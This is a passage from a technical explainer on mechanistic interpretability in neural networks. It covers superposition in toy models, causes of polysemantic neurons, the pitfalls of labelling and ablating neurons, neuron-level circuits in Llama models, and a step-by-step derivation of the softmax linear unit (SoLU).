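To see which pull is stronger, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons, 1,000 networks at each level of feature rarity, and examined the best of each thousand. When features were common, neurons tended to represent one feature each. As features became rarer, neurons represented a few features each, then more, and some networks contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons. However, the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task. When the team added hidden biases, training made them positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

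The team therefore switched to a task that needs the ReLU. Features could now be negative, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. The team gave networks 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features without sharing. When features were common, each neuron again represented only one. When they were rare enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Networks can therefore use superposition to compute with features as well as to store them.

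When features were moderately rare, neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature, while others were highly mixed. Many mixed neurons had a large weight from one feature and small weights from others. Nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the main feature, which may be why a neuron's top examples can mislead, as they did for the "prime factors" neuron.

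The weights also show how a network limits the errors that arise when two features share a neuron. One neuron received 2A − B/2, and the network multiplied its activation by 1/2 for the A output and by 2 for the B output. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is 1/2, so the B output is correctly 1 and the A output is off by only 1/4. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2, so the A output is correctly 1, but the B output is 4 when it should be zero. A separate neuron that is active when A is positive then pushes the B output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

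### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not prove superposition. Dense coding produces them even when there are no more features than neurons. If two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and a 45-degree rotation gives each its own neuron. With more features than neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of features, not neurons. The feature directions must overlap, and one decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a stated error.

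*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons in general to such a change of coordinates, and says that activation functions like GELU only partly realign features with the axes. Its example is a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars. This account fits rotated features but not the toy networks above, which have more features than dimensions, so no choice of coordinates would separate them.

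A neuron can also look polysemantic because of the computation it performs. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so some neurons respond to x + y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that such a neuron responds to both and might call it polysemantic. Yet the network has four neurons for a problem with only two dimensions, so a shortage of neurons is not the cause. The note concedes that this cannot explain the clearest cases in language models, where the triggers are almost certainly unrelated.

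Training can produce mixed neurons too. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the hypothesis that noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a safeguard. The usual training loss can also favour mixed neurons, even without superposition.

### Collisions at the start of training

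Some mixing may be an accident of the random weights that training starts from. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Their network resembles the first toy model, with an added penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. A feature's largest weight therefore grows while the others shrink to zero, so the feature usually ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start.

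Two features collide if they favour the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, any given pair has a 1/m chance of colliding, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/2m collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one loses the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, as with A and B above, so the output ReLU hides the interference and both features stay. This predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, so a network with 256 features should have about 64 if it has 256 neurons and about four if it has 4,096. According to *Incidental polysemanticity*, an online report of the same work, experiments over this range matched the formula well.

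The cause of the mixing matters for removing it. A network no longer needs superposition once it has as many neurons as features, but accidental collisions continue until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. Removing these collisions need not reduce performance, though, because the network gains nothing from them. The report suggests copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy would keep one feature. It does not report a test of this idea.

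Accidental sharing of neurons persists unusually easily in this set-up because no training example contains two features, so sharing never causes an error. The set-up also includes a penalty on activations that developers do not normally use to train language models. If two features sometimes occurred together, the network would be under pressure to separate them. But that pressure may be very weak for unrelated features in real text, and random variation in training could overwhelm it. Lecomte and colleagues present their explanation as an addition to superposition, and nobody has measured how much of the mixing in large models each accounts for.

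Different starting weights can also reduce mixing. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that began training with negative biases had many more monosemantic neurons, with no increase in loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features. At least in that task, some of the mixing had not been improving performance.

### When neurons specialise

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied a task that favours neurons that each represent one feature. Each input was a list of 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. One of the first 25 numbers was close to 1, and its position marked the cluster. The value to predict depended on one of the next 25 numbers, a different one for each cluster. The last ten numbers were irrelevant. The researchers trained MLPs with 4,096 neurons on this task without cluster labels.

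They called a neuron specialised if its incoming weights were concentrated almost entirely on the two numbers that mattered for one cluster. They then measured how much of each specialised neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster. A neuron that responded equally to every cluster would score 4 percent, and the table counts those above 50 percent as monosemantic. The table includes only active neurons, defined as the smallest set that accounted for 99.9 percent of the layer's importance to the output. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated layers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

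| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised | Monosemantic, among specialised | Both, among active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons counted as specialised, so training must have produced the specialisation. Specialised neurons also appeared when the clusters' directions overlapped. The specialisation was useful too, because as the number of clusters grew, the MLPs needed less data than methods that look for one small set of directions for all inputs. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved such an advantage in a simplified setting.

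These networks had over 160 neurons per cluster, and every input belonged to exactly one cluster, so there was little need for superposition. Yet with every activation function tested, most active neurons were not both specialised and monosemantic. Spare neurons make such neurons more likely but do not guarantee them. The choice of activation function also made a large difference, although the experiments did not include SoLU.

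### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition too, and to contain both clean and mixed neurons. They were much less sure that the geometry would carry over, and suspected it was partly a peculiarity of their set-up. The regular shapes depend on features being equally common and equally important. Making one feature in a pentagon of five about 2.5 times rarer than the others was enough to collapse the shape into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature missing.

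The evidence from language models is indirect but consistent with superposition. Phrase neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, as we would expect if the network uses its biases to filter out interference. The SoLU experiments had also given some evidence for superposition a few months before the toy models appeared. To demonstrate it directly, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and they can't check the count against a known list as they can in a toy network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the mixing, and its author knows of no clear demonstration in a real model that any of it has another cause.

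The same note questions how the toy model's loss counts any positive interference that survives the ReLU, however small. A real network might ignore tiny false signals, in which case its layers could hold many more overlapping features than the toy model suggests. The note cites a Google DeepMind finding that sparse autoencoders work better when they round small values down to zero, though DeepMind's researchers explained the improvement differently.

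## How mixed neurons obstruct explanation

To explain an MLP layer through its neurons, a researcher labels each neuron, reads the weights that connect labelled neurons, and changes some activations to test the explanation. Someone who trusts the labels might also monitor the neurons while the model is in use. Mixed neurons cause a different problem at each of these steps. But recent work suggests that neurons are good units for at least one purpose, finding the small part of a model that performs a given task.

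### Labelling from the strongest examples

Suppose a neuron responds to five features. Feature A occurs on one token in 10,000 and gives the neuron an activation of 8. Each of the other four occurs on one token in 1,000 and gives an activation of 2. In a million tokens, A activates the neuron 100 times and the others together activate it 4,000 times. A researcher who reads the 20 strongest examples sees only A, which accounts for about 2 percent of the activations.

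A larger corpus doesn't help, because in a billion tokens the 100,000 strongest examples would all be A. A also accounts for only a small part of what the neuron does. The neuron's push on the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so over a million tokens A contributes 100 × 8 = 800 and the other features contribute 4,000 × 2 = 8,000. The label "A" is therefore correct for the neuron's strongest effects but leaves out about 91 percent of its total effect.

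A random sample of activations has the opposite weakness, since 20 of them would include no case of A about 61 percent of the time. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. For the invented neuron, this would show A in the top interval and the other features in the third. They report that many mixed neurons seem to have one meaning if a rater sees only the top examples. A rater also judged the neurons of their one-layer model across the whole range, without knowing which units were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not even guess what it represented. Elhage and colleagues, who had rated SoLU neurons by their top examples, also lost confidence in that measure later.

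The choice of corpus can also mislead researchers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an older Google model that turns sentences into vectors. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through it and, for each collection, read the ten sentences that most activated a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with the date of an event, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, briefcase or coat. A researcher using only one collection would have found a clear label that failed on the others.

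Coordinates often showed different patterns in different collections of text. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists, compared with 14 percent of random lists, but the average coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 percent of word-coordinate pairs within any one collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. A few coordinates therefore kept some meaning across collections, but most of what coordinates seemed to track was specific to one kind of text.

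This illusion may have causes other than mixed neurons. The coordinates belong to the vector that leaves BERT's final layer, not to the hidden vector of an MLP layer, and random directions produced the illusion just as often. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often similar, even if the direction represents nothing. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest along the direction in each. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one found 40 patterns in 25 lists and another found 23 in 40.

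Combining the collections would not have solved the problem. When the researchers compared the top ten activations from two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, one collection would fill the combined top ten and hide the other's pattern, just as A hides the other four features. Researchers therefore need to test a label on several kinds of text and at several levels of activation.

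### Reading the weights

The weight between two neurons can be informative if both neurons have clear meanings. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how the image classifier Inception v1 detects curves. A neuron for a curve at a particular angle receives strong positive weights from simpler curve neurons in an earlier layer, and these weights are arranged along the shape of the curve. The researchers could read a procedure for finding curves directly from the weights.

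Mixed neurons make the weights between neurons much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

The weight from a single neuron can mislead a researcher when that neuron responds to several features. Suppose feature X activates neurons 1 and 2, feature Y activates neurons 1 and 3, and feature Z activates neurons 2 and 3, always at strength 1. A later neuron that should respond only to X can have weights of 1, 1 and −1 from the three neurons. X then gives it 1 + 1 = 2, while Y and Z each give it 1 − 1 = 0. A researcher who had labelled neuron 1 "Y" would conclude from its weight that Y excites the later neuron, while one who had labelled neuron 3 "Y" would conclude that Y inhibits it. Y actually has no effect, but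 a researcher can see this only by adding the contributions of neurons 1 and 3, which requires already knowing that Y activates both.

Some weights may have no function. Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model twice from different random weights and used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for Arabic script in each. They compared how strongly the two features pushed the model towards each next token. Both pushed strongly towards Arabic tokens, but their effects on other tokens, which were small and far more numerous, were largely uncorrelated. The researchers suspect that these small effects are interference, which the model would remove if it had enough room. If so, we can learn nothing about what the feature is for from most of the individual weights, even when we know the feature's direction.

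### Changing an activation

A researcher can test a neuron's label by setting the neuron to zero and checking whether the model gets worse at the task the label describes. In the invented example, silencing the neuron to remove A would affect 100 tokens that contain A, but also 4,000 that don't.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured side effects of this kind in several models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They masked the units most associated with one concept, such as a category of news, to try to erase it. With each of the three methods they used to choose the units, the model also got worse at recognising other concepts. In GPT-2, the 30 percent of units most active on positive film reviews and the 30 percent most active on negative ones overlapped by more than 60 percent.

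The overlap is weak evidence of unrelated meanings, because positive and negative reviews share a subject and much of their vocabulary. The units are also coordinates of each layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons. But the side effects are a practical problem whatever their cause, and Haider and colleagues reduced them by intervening only when a unit's activation was within τ standard deviations of its mean. They calculated the mean and standard deviation on the target concept and chose the constant τ. Compared with masking whole units, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or 14 on Llama. With the invented neuron, the method could separate A, which has an activation of 8, from the four features with an activation of 2, but it could not separate those four from each other.

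*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports experiments on words with more than one sense, such as "match" and "light". Silencing neurons that respond alike to both senses of "match" harmed the model's handling of both equally. Silencing neurons that distinguish the senses was 5.5 times as specific to the intended sense for "match" and 12 times for "light". A neuron that responds to both senses need not be polysemantic, since it may detect only the spelling, which is a single feature. Either way, it is useless for changing how the model handles just one sense.

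Researchers can also intervene on a combination of directions, called a subspace, by replacing its contents with those from another input. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that this may create its own interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Moving from neurons to directions therefore avoids one difficulty, but researchers still have to agree on what a successful intervention proves.

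### Monitoring for a feature

A feature that spreads thinly over many neurons may not show up clearly in any of them. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is an example. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which its activation is above 5. The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 of the layer's 512 neurons, and the three largest are negative.

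The researchers searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic and found only one Arabic example, in a neuron with 18 English ones. The neuron whose activations best matched the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a tiny part. The researchers conclude that the feature would be "effectively invisible" to anyone who examined the model neuron by neuron. They also found no neuron with Hebrew among its top examples, although the model has a feature for Hebrew script. The neuron that best matched their feature for DNA sequences was active mostly on other things.

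A feature spread across many neurons can be easier to detect by adding their activations together than by looking at one neuron. As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature occurs on 0.13 percent of tokens with a strength of 5 and has a coefficient of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, so it raises each neuron's activation by 0.5. Suppose other features also make each neuron vary independently around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever one neuron is more than 2 above its average would catch about 87 of the 1,300 true cases in a million tokens, with about 22,700 false alarms. If the monitor instead multiplies each of the 100 activations by 0.1 and adds the results, the feature raises the total by 5, while the total's standard deviation is still 1. Raising an alarm when the total is more than 4 above its average would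 catch about 1,090 true cases, with about 30 false alarms.

A researcher has to know the feature's direction to build the better monitor. An ordinary linear probe can find that direction from labelled examples. A feature that nobody thought to look for is harder to find, because a researcher reading the neurons one by one would see no sign of it.

### Small circuits of neurons

Because of these problems, many researchers stopped using neurons as their basic units and turned to learned features, especially those of sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They studied circuits, sets of connected units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. If each feature spreads over many neurons, we might expect a circuit of neurons to be far larger than a circuit of learned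 features.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Some sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". Each of the four sentence templates had 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

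To test a circuit, the researchers fixed every unit outside it at its average activation. They then measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. A circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every unit is fixed at its average. If the full model gives 5, the circuit gives 4.6 and nothing gives 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other units alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should be as harmful as fixing every unit.

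Earlier comparisons often mistakenly represented neurons by the output of the MLP layer, after the matrix W₂ (the "down-projection") has mixed all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before W₂. They believe the difference in results arises because only the activations have a privileged basis. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs.

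The second improvement was a better way to choose neurons. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate each one's importance from gradients, which measure how much the result changes when an activation changes slightly. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP) instead. For a given input, RelP treats the attention pattern, the normalisation scale and the sigmoid part of the activation function as constants. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two inputs by the gradient in this simplified model. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients they tested.

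In Llama's gated layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the activation, so RelP halves both. RelP uses the simplified model only to rank neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness in a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. This count includes a neuron twice if it is used at two positions in a sentence. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness, even though they could include the autoencoder's error term, the part of the activations that its features do not reproduce. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits of activations were again far smaller than circuits of outputs and competitive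 with circuits of learned features.

### Why a small circuit can contain mixed neurons

The size of a circuit is a poor indicator of how many meanings its neurons have. In the earlier example of four neurons that represent six features, the circuit for any one feature contains only two neurons, but each neuron helps represent three features. The agreement test cannot detect such sharing because its sentences follow a few fixed templates. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean would do as well in the test as one that responds only to plural subjects, since no test sentence is in Korean.

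The labels of the neurons in these circuits suggest that some are mixed. Arora and colleagues used labels written by a language model, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One important neuron in an agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task. Another is labeled with chemical production processes for its positive activations and French words such as "pourrait" and "va" for its negative ones. Neither label describes a detector for plural subjects, although automated labels can be wrong.

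The researchers also traced how the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Weakening the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. These results are good evidence that some neurons have a clear role in the task. But the researchers chose these 23 neurons for their descriptions, so the results do not show what the other 234 are like.

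Arora and colleagues defend the use of neurons without claiming that every neuron has one meaning. One of their reasons is that learned features have problems of their own. Part of the model's computation ends up in the autoencoder's error term, which nobody can interpret. A learned feature can also split into several narrower ones, or be partly absorbed by a more specific feature that activates in its place on some inputs. The researchers argue that splitting and absorption make learned features polysemantic too. Neurons are part of the model, so they require no extra training and leave no error term. This is a good reason to start with neurons when looking for a circuit, but it doesn't make their labels more reliable.

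The neurons that matter for a task also seem to vary between examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Each circuit contained the highest-scoring 10 percent of MLP neurons. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4 percent of a typical circuit. Two scoring methods, RelP and a form of integrated gradients, also selected largely different neurons for the same task. Still, silencing the shared neurons harmed performance on the task much more than silencing random neurons, and more than silencing the neurons for other tasks.

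These circuits contain tens of thousands of neurons, many of which probably matter little, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. The tasks also vary more than the agreement templates do. Still, the result suggests that a circuit found by averaging over a task may describe individual examples poorly. Li and Subramani list polysemantic neurons as one possible reason.

For *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million varied prompts rather than hand-picked tasks. They recorded which neurons mattered for each prediction and looked for groups that kept appearing together. One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The model's preferred next word had an average probability of 0.57, and removing the group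 changed that probability by 0.42 on average. When the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that are active on most text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the average change was only 0.08.

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so testing one alone would have suggested it was unimportant. The group has a very specific role. Of the 20,339 new prompts on which it passed the researchers' tests, 99.7 percent ended in "an". Its members may have other roles on other text, as the "social security" neurons do.

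Such groups cover only part of what the model does. On ten million new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3 percent of cases, and the contributions of at least twelve layers in 3.3 percent. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the remaining predictions may depend on too many neurons at once, or on groups the search missed.

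## The softmax linear unit, step by step

When neurons mix features, researchers can either search a trained model for the directions along which its features lie or train a model that mixes them less. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried the second approach because they expected superposition to be easier to avoid during training than to untangle afterwards.

Researchers who study neural networks can choose the architecture, which plays the role of the processor in an ordinary program. People who reverse engineer programs don't have that choice. The Anthropic team point out that a program may be easier to decipher if it uses processor instructions made for its task, and they hoped a better-chosen MLP layer would help in a similar way. Nobody had designed the standard layer to keep features apart, so even simple changes were worth trying.

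Elhage and colleagues expected reverse-engineering any large network to remain a major project, but they wanted to make it easier. Their aim was more modest than that behind some other interpretable models. Lattice networks, for example, guarantee that the output moves in only one direction as a chosen input rises, and some medical systems consist of rules that a doctor can read.

### Properties that might keep features apart

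The team listed five properties that might push features to line up with neurons. They gave an informal argument for each, mostly about what superposition requires.

The first item on the list is activation sparsity. Mixed neurons need other active neurons to resolve their ambiguity, as with the three "social security" neurons, so superposition tends to need more active neurons than there are features present. If the architecture keeps most neurons inactive, fewer are available to resolve the ambiguity. With only one neuron active at a time, the four-neuron layer in the earlier example could distinguish four features instead of six.

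Lateral inhibition, the neuroscience term for an active neuron suppressing others, is a more direct way to limit the helpers. In an MLP layer, each active neuron would reduce the activity of the rest. A badly designed version could make all the neurons suppress each other, leaving only small activations.

A superlinear activation function, whose output grows more than proportionally with its input, favours features concentrated in few neurons. For example, if f(x) = x² for positive x, a feature that gives one neuron an input of x produces an output of x². If the same feature is spread evenly over N neurons and the input vector keeps its length, each neuron receives x/√N and outputs x²/N. The output vector then has length √N · x²/N = x²/√N. With N = 4, spreading the feature halves its strength, so the network needs larger weights to compensate. Superlinearity also increases interference when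 two features use one neuron at the same time, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, stress that the function boosts or suppresses individual neurons, so it could favour features that line up with them.

Weight sparsity, the fourth property, would limit the connections between neurons. A relationship between two features in neighbouring layers would need only one weight if every feature had its own neuron, but would be spread over many small weights if the features were mixed. Encouraging most weights to be zero might therefore discourage mixing. But this argument requires a privileged basis at both ends of the weight matrix. In a transformer, one end of each MLP matrix is the residual stream, which the architecture doesn't give a privileged basis, so Elhage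 and colleagues considered this property a poor fit.

The last idea was to provide more neurons for the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, adding more should reduce it. Enlarging the model may not help, because a more capable model may also have more features to represent.

SoLU provides lateral inhibition, superlinearity and approximate activation sparsity. It doesn't make the weights sparse or add neurons.

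### From GELU to SoLU

The derivation starts from GELU, which is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid decides what share of the input gets through. We can also write it as

sigmoid(x) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(0))

which is the share that softmax gives to x in the two-item list (x, 0). A GELU neuron therefore competes only with a fixed zero. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer, and dropped the factor of 1.7:

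SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

or, for the whole vector, SoLU(x) = x·softmax(x), with the multiplication done entry by entry. Each neuron now competes with the other neurons at the same token position. Other positions have no effect on it. Unlike GELU, SoLU therefore needs the inputs of the whole layer to compute any one neuron's output.

SoLU replaces the activation function in the MLP layer, which becomes W₂·SoLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The two matrices are the same as before, and SoLU has no weights of its own. People sometimes describe it as an extra layer, which may be because the team also added a LayerNorm after SoLU, as a separate step, to recover lost performance. In contrast, *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) does add a layer to an image network, inserting a softmax-based "lateral inhibition layer" between a convolution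 (a filter applied across the image) and the usual activation function.

The table compares the two activation functions on small examples. The first three inputs come from the SoLU paper, which rounds its results to whole numbers or simple fractions.

| Input | Softmax shares | GELU (approximate) | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
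| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | 0.85 each | 0.25 each |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.25 each | 1.94 each | 0.50 each |

In the first row, the large inputs are four times the small ones, but the large outputs are about 80 times the small ones. With GELU, the large outputs would be only 4.7 times the small ones. The two large inputs also reduce each other's outputs, since a lone 4 gives 3.79 but each 4 in the pair gives only 1.91.

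Elhage and colleagues contrast (4, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 1, 1, 1) to show that SoLU preserves a feature on one neuron and suppresses a feature spread over several. This comparison slightly overstates SoLU's effect because the first vector is already twice as long as the second. A fairer test uses (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU still has the intended effect, reducing the length of the spread-out vector from 4 to 1 and that of the concentrated vector only to 3.79. GELU barely distinguishes the two, giving lengths of 3.87 for the spread-out vector and 4.00 for the concentrated one.

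SoLU is noticeably superlinear only while other neurons take up a significant share of the softmax. With three other neurons at zero, inputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give outputs of about 0.48, 1.42, 3.79 and 7.99. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 triples the output, but doubling it from 4 to 8 only slightly more than doubles it, because the neuron's softmax weight is already about 0.95 at an input of 4 and can't exceed 1.

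### How one neuron suppresses another

Write sᵢ for neuron i's softmax share and yᵢ = xᵢ·sᵢ for its output. Another neuron's input xⱼ affects yᵢ only through the sum at the bottom of the softmax, so for j ≠ i

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −xᵢ·sᵢ·sⱼ

With ReLU or GELU, the derivative of neuron i's output with respect to another neuron's input is zero. With SoLU, it is negative whenever neuron i's own input, xᵢ, is positive, so raising any other neuron's input lowers neuron i's output. If xᵢ is negative, the output is also negative, and raising another neuron's input moves it up towards zero.

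The factor sⱼ means that a neuron inhibits others in proportion to its own share. At inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the first neuron's output falls at a rate of 0.91 per unit increase in the third neuron's input, but only 0.045 per unit increase in the second's. A small lead in input can also produce a large lead in output. If the first input rises from 4 to 5, the first neuron's output rises from 1.91 to 3.56, and the third's drops from 1.91 to 1.05.

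Since xᵢ·sᵢ is yᵢ, the derivative equals −yᵢ·sⱼ. A small rise in xⱼ therefore cuts every other output by the same percentage. This inhibition weakens a clean neuron by the same proportion as a mixed neuron's helpers, and the ratio between any two of these outputs depends only on their two inputs. The added LayerNorm can undo a change that scales all the activations equally.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automated method for interpreting neurons, says that SoLU penalises many neurons in a layer for firing at once. The penalty is that when many neurons are active, each passes a weaker signal to the next step. SoLU doesn't add a penalty to the training loss, so the model still trains only to predict text.

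Competition affects learning too. A neuron's output responds to its own input at a rate of

∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = sᵢ + xᵢ·sᵢ·(1 − sᵢ)

At (4, 1, 4, 1), this rate is about 1.47 for the strong neurons and 0.047 for the weak ones. Training uses such rates to update weights, so if the loss were equally sensitive to every output, the strong neurons would receive updates about 31 times as large through their own outputs. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* proves a similar effect for its own function, which amplifies the winning neuron's gradients relative to those of other neurons in its group. That function's amplification factors rose steadily, as intended, only with stronger limits on the weights or with inputs kept between −6 and 6. The SoLU formula has no such limit.

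SoLU does not switch a neuron off completely, even when other neurons have much larger inputs. The softmax gives every neuron a nonzero share, so a neuron's output is exactly zero only if its input is. The SoLU paper therefore claims only approximate sparsity. Counting the active neurons requires choosing a cutoff, and activations below it can still carry information to later layers.

### Earlier uses of competition and sparsity

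SoLU is built from older ideas, the most obvious being lateral inhibition. Barez and colleagues still describe SoLU in those terms in their 2026 survey. They classify it as feature-sparse training, a group of methods that build interpretability into the model instead of extracting it afterwards.

In a winner-take-all layer, the neuron with the largest input stays active and the rest go to zero. SoLU is a softer version whose strictness depends partly on training. Inputs of (4, 3, 0, 0) give (2.85, 0.79, 0, 0), so the second neuron keeps a sizeable output. If training made the incoming weights and biases five times as large, the inputs would be (20, 15, 0, 0) and the outputs about (19.87, 0.10, 0, 0). The ratio between the first two inputs is unchanged, but the first output is now about 200 times the second, up from 3.6 times.

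Sparse coding, a theory of how the brain's primary visual cortex represents images, describes each image with only a few elements from a large set. Researchers usually justified it by biological plausibility or the statistics of natural images. Elhage and colleagues suspect that it owed much of its popularity to its interpretable results, such as Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes at a particular angle. They found the same appeal in non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks data into parts that can only be added together. Making word embeddings sparse has also given them a privileged basis, which they otherwise lack. These precedents make it plausible that sparse activations would be easier to interpret. However, SoLU only applies a formula, while sparse coding searches for a small set of elements that reconstructs the input well.

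Geva and colleagues had already described the MLP layer as a key-value memory, a reading that leads naturally to softmax. They treated each row of W₁ as a key that matches certain inputs and the corresponding column of W₂ as the value that the layer adds when the key matches. Older key-value memory networks passed the match scores through a softmax and returned a weighted average of the values. Geva and colleagues noted that an ordinary MLP layer works almost the same way, except that its activation function does not normalise the scores.

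SoLU brings the softmax back but also multiplies each share by the score itself. If no key matches and all four scores are zero, a softmax memory gives each value a weight of 0.25 and returns their average. SoLU gives each value a weight of zero, so the layer adds only its constant b₂. The extra factor also preserves the strength of a match. When the scores change from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0, 0), the first value's weight barely rises under softmax, from 0.95 to 0.999, but roughly doubles under SoLU, from 3.8 to 8.0.

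### Layers with thousands of neurons

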